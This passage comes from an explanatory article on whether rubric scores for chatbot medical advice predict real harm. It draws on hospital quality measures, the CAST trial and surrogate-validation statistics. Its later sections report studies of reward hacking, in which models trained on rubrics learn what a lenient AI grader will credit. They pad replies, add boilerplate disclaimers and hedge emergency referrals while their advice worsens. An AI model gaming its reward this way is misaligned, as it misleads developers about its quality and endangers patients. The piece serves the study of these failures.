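|---|---|---|
| Discharge instructions | 66% | 0.90 (0.66–1.23) |
| Test of heart function | 89% | 0.91 (0.65–1.28) |
| ACE inhibitor or similar drug | 83% | 0.61 (0.35–1.06) |
| Advice to stop smoking | 62% | 0.75 (0.41–1.37) |
| Anticoagulant for an irregular heartbeat | 53% | 0.74 (0.50–1.09) |
| Beta-blocker (not an official measure) | 84% | 0.48 (0.30–0.79) |

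None of the five official measures significantly predicted survival, but this finding is weaker than the word "trivial" in the headline suggests, because all five estimates point towards benefit and the intervals are wide enough to include large effects. Compliance can also mean very little in practice. Phillips points out that advice on smoking would count whether a clinician gave it seriously or just as a formality.

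Beta-blocker use, the strongest predictor, was missing from the official list. The apparent halving of deaths is probably an overestimate, because randomised trials in heart failure found that beta-blockers cut deaths by about a third. Doctors tend to withhold these drugs from the frailest patients, who are more likely to die anyway. The same problem would arise if researchers simply compared people who received good and bad chatbot replies, since people who are confused or very ill may describe their symptoms badly and so get worse replies.

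Other studies show that whether a score predicts deaths depends heavily on which measures it includes. Patterson, Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *Process of Care Performance Measures and Long-Term Outcomes*, found no relationship between hospitals' combined heart-failure scores and deaths within a year among 22,750 patients. Hess and colleagues, however, found that heart-failure patients at outpatient practices in the top quarter for compliance died at a rate 20% lower than those at practices in the bottom quarter, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Does Compliance With Cardiac Performance Measures Improve Real-World Outcomes in Ambulatory Care?* (2026). They attribute this to drugs that trials had already shown to save lives. They found no link between deaths and the combined score for coronary disease, even though one item in it, the use of beta-blockers, was associated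 with fewer deaths.

A badly worded measure can give better scores to care with worse outcomes. One US measure for lung cancer counts hospitals as compliant if certain patients do not have surgery as their first treatment. *Hospital‐level compliance with the commission on cancer’s quality of care measures* reports that 16.4% of the eligible patients had no treatment, which the measure counted as compliant. Patients whose care met the measure had markedly worse survival. A rubric that gives credit for avoiding a dangerous recommendation has the same weakness if a reply that recommends nothing also earns the credit.

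### Why a valid step can predict little

A step can save lives and still explain almost none of the difference between hospitals, because nearly all of them carry it out. Suppose a treatment lowers the death rate from 12% to 10%, and hospitals are otherwise identical. A hospital's death rate is then:

death rate = 12% − 2% × (share of patients treated)

A hospital that treats 98% of its patients will have a death rate of 10.04%, and one that treats 90% will have a rate of 10.20%, a difference of 16 deaths per 10,000 patients. At a hospital with 200 such patients a year, chance alone could move the annual rate by about 4 percentage points in either direction, so this difference would be too small to detect. If the second hospital treated only 40%, its rate would be 11.2%, and the difference would be about seven times as large.

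This may help explain why *Association Between Hospital Process Performance and Outcomes* (Peterson, Roe and colleagues, 2006) found a stronger relationship for patients with heart attacks or unstable angina. Compliance with guidelines ranged from 63% in the bottom quarter of the 350 hospitals to 82% in the top. HealthDay's *Hospital Adherence to Guidelines Improves Heart Patient Outcome* gives unadjusted death rates of 6.31% for the bottom quarter and 4.15% for the top, but some of the difference arose because the hospitals treated different patients. After adjustment, each 10-point rise in compliance was associated with 10% lower odds of death, which would make the odds about 18% lower across the 19-point gap between the two groups.

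Medicare's administrators call a measure "topped out" when scores cluster near the top. In CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017), a measure qualifies if the 75th and 90th percentiles are statistically indistinguishable and the overall spread is small. But scores may look uniformly high only because of who reports them. AuntMinnie's *Most MIPS quality measures 'topped out' based on a fraction of physicians* describes a study of a Medicare payment scheme in which many topped-out measures were based on reports from a relatively small share of eligible doctors. AI benchmark scores could also look uniformly high because developers choose which results to publish.

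Limited variation doesn't fully explain the weak results. Only 53% of eligible patients in the Fonarow study received an anticoagulant, so treatment varied enough for a difference in outcomes to appear. A weak correlation also doesn't justify dropping a criterion. If every leading model told the man with chest pain to call an ambulance, that criterion wouldn't help rank them, but a model that stopped doing so would be dangerous.

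Small differences between high scores can also matter more for chatbots than for hospitals. Most patients who die of a heart attack in hospital would have died even if they had received every recommended treatment, so a few missed treatments barely change the number of deaths. But if missed referrals cause most of the injuries from a chatbot's advice, a model that refers 98% of emergencies could cause nearly twice as many injuries as one that refers 99%.

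### CAST and the surrogate that misled doctors

Hospital scores and rubric scores are both surrogates for what happens to people. The best-known warning about surrogates comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats and expected deaths to fall.

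CAST tested that assumption. The researchers first gave patients the drugs, and only those whose extra beats went away could enter the main comparison. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

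The extra heartbeats predicted death well in patients who took no drug. But the drugs also affected the heart in ways that a count of extra beats did not capture, and they could trigger fatal rhythms. So even when a measure predicts who will come to harm, improving it may not prevent that harm.

The same distinction applies to rubrics. If people who received higher-scoring replies suffered less harm, that would be useful evidence about the replies. But it would not show that an update that raises the average score makes people safer, because the update might also make the model more persuasive.

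### Prentice's conditions

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. Statisticians usually present it as four conditions, shown here with their equivalents for a rubric.

| Condition | Equivalent for a model update and a rubric |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | The update changes the score |
| The treatment changes the outcome | The update changes how many people come to harm |
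| The surrogate is related to the outcome | Harm is less common after higher-scoring replies |
| The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome | Among replies with the same score, harm is equally common with the old and new versions |

The last condition is the most demanding. In symbols, where P means probability:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The equation means that once researchers know the value of the surrogate, also knowing which treatment a person received doesn't help them predict the outcome. CAST's drugs failed this condition because they raised the risk of death by another route. An update that made an AI more persuasive would fail it too, because more readers would act on a dangerous reply with the same score.

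Researchers can hardly ever prove that a surrogate meets the last condition, though they can show that it fails. A trial that finds no remaining difference between the treatments may just be too small to detect one. The comparison is also more open to bias than an ordinary randomized one, because researchers assigned the model version at random but not the score.

### Testing a surrogate across many trials

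Statisticians therefore turned to a test that uses many trials together. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues set out a standard version in 2000. For each trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, then fit a line:

effect on outcome = *a* + *b* × (effect on surrogate) + error

The slope *b* is how much the outcome improves for each unit of improvement in the surrogate. The intercept *a* should be close to zero, because a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate shouldn't change the outcome. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain.

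Some surrogate outcomes predict the final outcome well. Sargent and colleagues (2005) pooled 18 trials of treatments given after surgery for colon cancer, with nearly 21,000 patients. The treatments' effects on survival without a recurrence correlated at about 0.9 with their effects on overall survival (an R² of about 0.8). Researchers could therefore judge similar treatments after three years of follow-up instead of five. A drug that works differently from those in the trials might need a new validation.

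To run this test on a rubric, a developer would need several pairs of model versions. For each pair, the developer would randomly assign each user to one version, grade the replies with the same rubric and grader, and record how many people in each group came to harm. The table shows invented results for six updates and two competing rubrics.

| Update | Fewer people harmed per 10,000 | Gain on rubric A, in points | Gain on rubric B, in points |
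|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 19 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 25 | 12 | 10 |
| **Trial-level R²** | | **0.98** | **0.12** |

Both scores rose and harm fell with every update, so any single trial would have seemed to support both rubrics. But only the gain on rubric A predicts how much harm an update prevents. Based on rubric A's fitted line, a seventh update that gained 5 points should prevent harm to about 10 people per 10,000. Rubric B's score rose most for an update with a middling benefit and least for one that prevented three times as much harm as the first update.

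Six trials would be a bare minimum. With only six, a rubric unrelated to harm would reach an R² of 0.5 or more by chance about 12% of the time. The updates would also have to differ in how much they changed the rubric score, and ideally some would lower it. Each trial would need to be very large, because harm is rare and random error in the outcome would hide any relationship between the score and harm.

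Nobody has assembled such a set of trials for AI advice. The two Penda studies come closest, because both compared graded errors with patients' outcomes. But both tested the same tool against no tool, so they would supply at most two data points, each with a wide margin of error. A cheaper start would be to repeat the Oxford experiment with six or more pairs of models and use people's decisions as the outcome. That would show whether rubric gains predict better decisions, although decisions about vignettes are also a surrogate for harm.

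### How far the comparison with AI advice goes

Rubrics for chatbot advice probably predict outcomes less well than the hospital studies suggest, because people may not follow the advice. When a hospital records that it gave a patient aspirin, the patient has normally taken it, but a reader told by a chatbot to call an ambulance may still stay at home. This should weaken prediction even for criteria based on strong clinical trials.

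There are also far fewer models than doctors or hospitals. Tamblyn and colleagues compared 3,424 doctors, while the latest version of NOHARM covers 45 language models, many from the same few companies. A popular model can repeat the same mistake with everyone who asks a similar question, whereas a doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. One unusual flaw in a model could therefore cause more harm than many improvements prevent, and a correlation across models might not reveal it.

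AI companies can assign people at random, which hospital researchers can rarely do. The studies of doctors and hospitals had to adjust for differences between patients, and nobody can be sure that the adjustments were enough. A company can avoid this problem by releasing an update to a random half of its users first and comparing the two versions.

The time needed to measure outcomes is a harder problem. Tamblyn and colleagues could wait up to 12 years for results because the doctors who took the exam were still practising, but a company may replace a chatbot within months, before anyone has finished counting the injuries. A developer could use results from earlier updates instead if the link between score gains and harm had held across many of them. But the developer would have to check that link again whenever a new version changed how people use the advice, for example by remembering their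 medical history or booking their appointments.

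## What happens when models are trained to satisfy the rubric?

A rubric that predicted harm well could stop doing so once developers used it to train the model. Software can check whether a program runs or a sum is right and reward the model accordingly, but it can't check advice this way, such as a reply to a man with chest pain. Developers therefore use a rubric score as the reward. The model may then learn to earn more points while its advice stays the same or gets worse, which is called reward hacking.

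### How a score becomes a reward

Researchers mostly use a method called group relative policy optimisation, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question, typically between 6 and 16.
2. An AI grader judges each reply against the criteria, and the weights turn its verdicts into a score.
3. The training software calculates each reply's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below the group's average.
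4. The software adjusts the model so that replies with a positive advantage become more likely and replies with a negative one become less likely.

The formula for the third step is:

advantage = (score − average score in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The table applies it to the invented chest-pain rubric. Three of the four replies were scored earlier. The fourth explains the warning signs, asks about medicines, uses plain language and adds, "Call an ambulance if it gets worse." A lenient grader counts that last sentence as telling him to seek emergency care now, but a strict grader does not.

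| Reply | Strict grader: score | Strict grader: advantage | Lenient grader: score | Lenient grader: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, but does not refer | 58% | +0.58 | 58% | +0.06 |
| "Call an ambulance now" | 58% | +0.58 | 58% | +0.06 |
| Explains, and advises waiting | 8% | −1.73 | 8% | −1.48 |
| Explains, and says to call "if it gets worse" | 58% | +0.58 | 100% | +1.35 |

Under either grader, training steers the model away from telling the man to wait at home. Training with the strict grader encourages the other three replies equally, although only one of them tells him to get help now. A better grader can't correct this, because the fault is in the rubric. Training with the lenient grader almost exclusively encourages a reply that may keep him at home, which is a fault in the grading.

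### Why a good measure can stop working

Before a model is trained on a rubric, its score can be a good sign of quality because the same knowledge helps it meet the criteria and give sound advice. But training on the rubric rewards anything that raises the score, including habits unrelated to medicine.

Suppose a lenient grader credits a reply with a referral whether it tells the man to call now or to call if it gets worse. At first, 90% of the credited replies tell him to call now, so 90% of the credit is deserved. If the hedged wording is easier to combine with the other criteria, training might raise its share of credited replies from 10% to 60%. Only 40% of the credit would then be deserved, even though the grader's standard hadn't changed.

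In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded this kind of change during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, and had both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the replies. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

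If GPT-4o-mini had always been too generous by the same amount, its scores would have peaked and declined as Claude's did. Most likely, the model was learning what GPT-4o-mini would accept. A developer could use the stronger grader throughout, but it cost about 20 times as much, and training requires grading every reply at every step.

### When the grader gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues measured faults in grading separately from faults in the rubric. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, using AI-generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same replies, but their grades were not used in training.

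Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly credited. They calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three outside graders rejected.

| Training grader | Medical criteria | Science criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

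By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the three outside graders unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the model's apparent new successes. The true share could be higher, because the count leaves out cases where any of the three agreed with GPT-4o-mini. Versions of the model with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the usual check on both training graders, comparing them with medical experts on replies from older models. GPT-4o-mini's macro F1 was 0.763 and GPT-OSS-120B's was 0.802, both higher than the 0.709 that HealthBench's own grader achieved on different criteria. The four-point difference on these ordinary replies would have given little warning of how far apart the two graders would be on replies that training had adapted to them.

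The researchers used AI models to classify 53,447 criteria that graders had wrongly marked as met. In 36.0% of cases, the reply met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In 34.6%, the grader assumed something the reply had not said, and in 29.4% it accepted something that was only related to what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that better graders make the same kinds of mistake less often.

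In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether graders notice when the required content is missing. They used GPT-5.5 to delete whatever the criterion asked for from 1,000 replies that had earned credit during training, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited replies, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave credit to 69.8%.

In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion is that the model should find out where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. Because the model can earn the points without asking where the patient lives, training does little to teach it to ask.

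### When the rubric leaves things out

A strong grader can prevent most undeserved credit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model's replies to 500 questions with those of the model trained with the strong grader. The three outside graders judged each pair both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

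The table shows the average ratings that the graders gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's replies were about 5,800 characters long, compared with 2,100 for the original model. The grading instructions probably made the reversal look larger, because graders were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate reply.

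The scale for factual correctness also counted wrong claims rather than measuring the proportion of claims that were wrong. One or two wrong claims earned a 5, and three or four earned a 3. A reply three times as long would therefore score lower even if the same fraction of its claims were wrong. Something like this seems to have happened. As replies to a given question included more of the content listed in the rubric, the number of false claims rose, but the proportion hardly changed. The number may still matter more to readers than the proportion, because acting on a single false claim can injure them.

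Safety fell by only 0.15 points, although the scale covered dangerous advice and missing warnings. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that training made replies worse to read and less accurate than that it made them more dangerous.

### Inclusion, avoidance and adding up

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics rewarded the model for adding things and rarely penalised it for adding the wrong ones. They had an AI model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. An expert can list the facts a good reply should contain, but not every way a reply might mislead.

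This could encourage padding. Suppose a model can add a sentence that has a 20% chance of earning 5 points and a 20% chance of containing an error that should lose it 5 points. If the rubric penalises every error, the sentence gains nothing on average. If it penalises only one error in ten, the sentence gains an average of 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9 points, so training will favour adding it.

The results fit this account. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can often meet those by adding the same sentence to every reply. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on a more balanced rubric, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline.

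*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points, because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a vital one. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score on criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

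Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case. One required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. In another reply, more than 2,000 characters came before the instruction to call 911.

Length alone doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers halved the limit on response length, the replies became 42% shorter, but the consensus score was still only 27.1. The score rose to 34.9 when they grouped the same criteria, word for word, and gave the model points only for meeting a whole group. This change recovered about a third of the loss without adding any criteria, so missing criteria can't explain the whole fall. Nor can adding up points for individual criteria, since most of the loss remained.

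The untrained model's score of 54.1 also makes it look somewhat better than it was. Its cautious replies left out most of what the conversation-specific criteria required, and the NOHARM results suggest that very cautious models can be dangerous because of such omissions. The effect of this kind of training also varied by subject. It lowered the equivalent score by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing.

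### What rubric training improves

Training on rubrics can also improve a model's scores on physician-written criteria it never trained on. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model trained with the strong grader improved from 0.214 to 0.316, an increase of almost half. The model trained with the weak grader exploited that grader, but its HealthBench score still peaked at 0.293 and ended at 0.277, well above where it started.

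HealthBench gives 76.1% of its weight to inclusion criteria, so some of this gain may come from longer replies. When the outside graders compared replies to HealthBench questions without using the rubric, they still preferred the original model in about 57% of the pairs with a clear winner. This preference was much weaker than the 78.4% on the other questions, and the average safety rating was almost unchanged.

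*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that rubric training need not produce bloated replies. The team, at the health company Optum, condensed HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 general ones, such as not inventing clinical information. An AI model chose the relevant criteria for each question. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 0.345 on the physicians' original criteria for new conversations, compared with 0.278 when trained with a one-line reward for following instructions.

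Average reply length fell from 683 to 364 tokens (word fragments). In one example, the user asked for a medical note about a child's ear infection. The original Qwen3-32B suggested examination findings that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum, while the trained version kept to the facts it was given.

One of the 29 criteria is that a reply should not be long or redundant, which probably helps explain the shorter replies. This gives some support to Mahmoud and colleagues' account, because it suggests that models can learn to avoid faults listed in the rubric. The choice of criteria also mattered a lot. When the researchers applied all 29 to every question, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.051.

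The training reward may not explain all of the improvement, because the model could also read the chosen criteria in its instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that access to the rubric can make a large difference on its own. Their untrained model earned about 75% of the points from the three outside graders when it could read the rubric. After training with the weak grader, it never earned more than 38% without seeing the rubric. People don't attach a rubric to their questions, but a developer could put general criteria like Optum's in a chatbot's instructions.

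### A heart-disease model and a clinician's verdict

These experiments measured the quality of text, mostly with AI graders that may share blind spots with the models they grade. The trained models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion for Kimi K2, an open model. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so some differences between their runs could be due to chance.

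One study did ask a clinician about potential harm. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions about heart disease, using a reward that gave partial credit and a bonus for doing well on rubrics with many criteria. On 500 heart-related HealthBench examples, the model's accuracy rose from 0.362 to 0.502, close to the 0.508 of GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model that had graded it during training.

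A practising clinician then reviewed 56 of the trained model's replies and rated eight (14.3%) as risking serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical input. With so few replies, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 26%.

The same clinician rated only one reply "unsafe", so the paper's summary reports that fewer than 2% were unsafe. The paper does not explain why eight replies could cause serious harm but only one was unsafe. Perhaps the clinician reserved "unsafe" for advice that was wrong in itself. Depending on which rating they used, a developer could report a danger rate of 2% or 14% from the same review.

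The clinician found only one incorrect fact in all 56 replies. The more common problems were:

- failing to ask for missing information (nine replies)
- overly broad disclaimers (five)
- missing an emergency referral (five)
- false reassurance (four)

A grader who checked only whether each statement was true would have passed nearly all of these replies. The model's average ratings were lowest for awareness of context (2.64 out of 5) and highest for communication with patients (4.05). A reader could easily find such replies clear and trustworthy without noticing that the model should have asked another question.

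This review can't show whether rubric training made the model more or less dangerous, because the clinician did not see the original model's replies. It does show that a model can score much higher on a rubric after training and still give potentially dangerous advice in about one reply in seven.

### Remedies and their results

Researchers have tried at least four ways to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. The table gives a main result for each, on scales from 0 to 100. The tests differ, so the rows can't be compared.

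| Remedy | Test | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group criteria that must all hold | Physicians' consensus criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Score a random half of the criteria at each step | HealthBench-Hard, late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Repair the rubric before training | Identifying the better of two replies | 70.1 | 77.1 |
| Adapt the rubric during training | Accuracy criteria in HealthBench-Hard | 7.2 | 10.3 |

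**Grouping criteria.** The version in the table uses the rewritten groups with failure clauses. It also raised the score on conversation-specific criteria, from 32.1 to 35.0, but the consensus score, 36.8, is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so padding still raises the score, and replies grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800.

Strict all-or-nothing credit may not be essential. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allowed partial credit within each group, the consensus score was 36.3, almost the same as with strict credit. When it put the whole rubric into a single group, every reply to a question received the same reward about two-thirds of the time, which left the model nothing to learn from in those cases.

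Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly left out some criteria at each step. A model can always satisfy "well organised" by opening every reply with a tidy summary, but this is rewarded less reliably if the criterion counts only half the time. The method raised the late-training score in science from 50.4 to 57.4, but leaving out 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none.

The method mainly slows the decline after the peak. On the medical test, the best score at any point was 31.5 with random subsets and 31.2 without them. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have scored higher than the run with subsets averaged late in training, which was 30.1. But the peak is hard to recognise because the training grader's score keeps rising. A developer could pay for a stronger grader to check the model at intervals, as these researchers did.

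Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They have the model write replies with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely the model would be to write the same replies without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the outside graders' score peaked.

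In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses in the rubric and repair them before training begins. One AI agent writes a bad reply that still earns full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. In one example, a reply that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia earns full marks, because the first rubric checks only the capital. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

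The tasks were general, and AI models wrote all the rubrics, so the method may not work as well for medical advice. An AI attacker can't expose a dangerous reply if neither it nor the AI judge recognises the danger. A physician could take the attacker's place and start by trying a reply such as "Call an ambulance if it gets worse."

**Adapting the rubric during training.** Fan and Yoon pause training at intervals to give more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing and to reword the ones it exploits. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The grader must also check that the reply contains the required content and supports it. Across three small models, accuracy on HealthBench-Hard was 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than with ordinary rubric training.

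Each result comes from a single training run. For one of the three models, a different training algorithm with an unchanged rubric did slightly better (13.3 compared with 13.0). When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh copy of that model on the final revised rubric, its score rose only from 8.8 to 9.0. The revisions seem to help mainly when they respond to what the model is getting wrong at the time, so a developer probably can't reuse the finished rubric for the next model.
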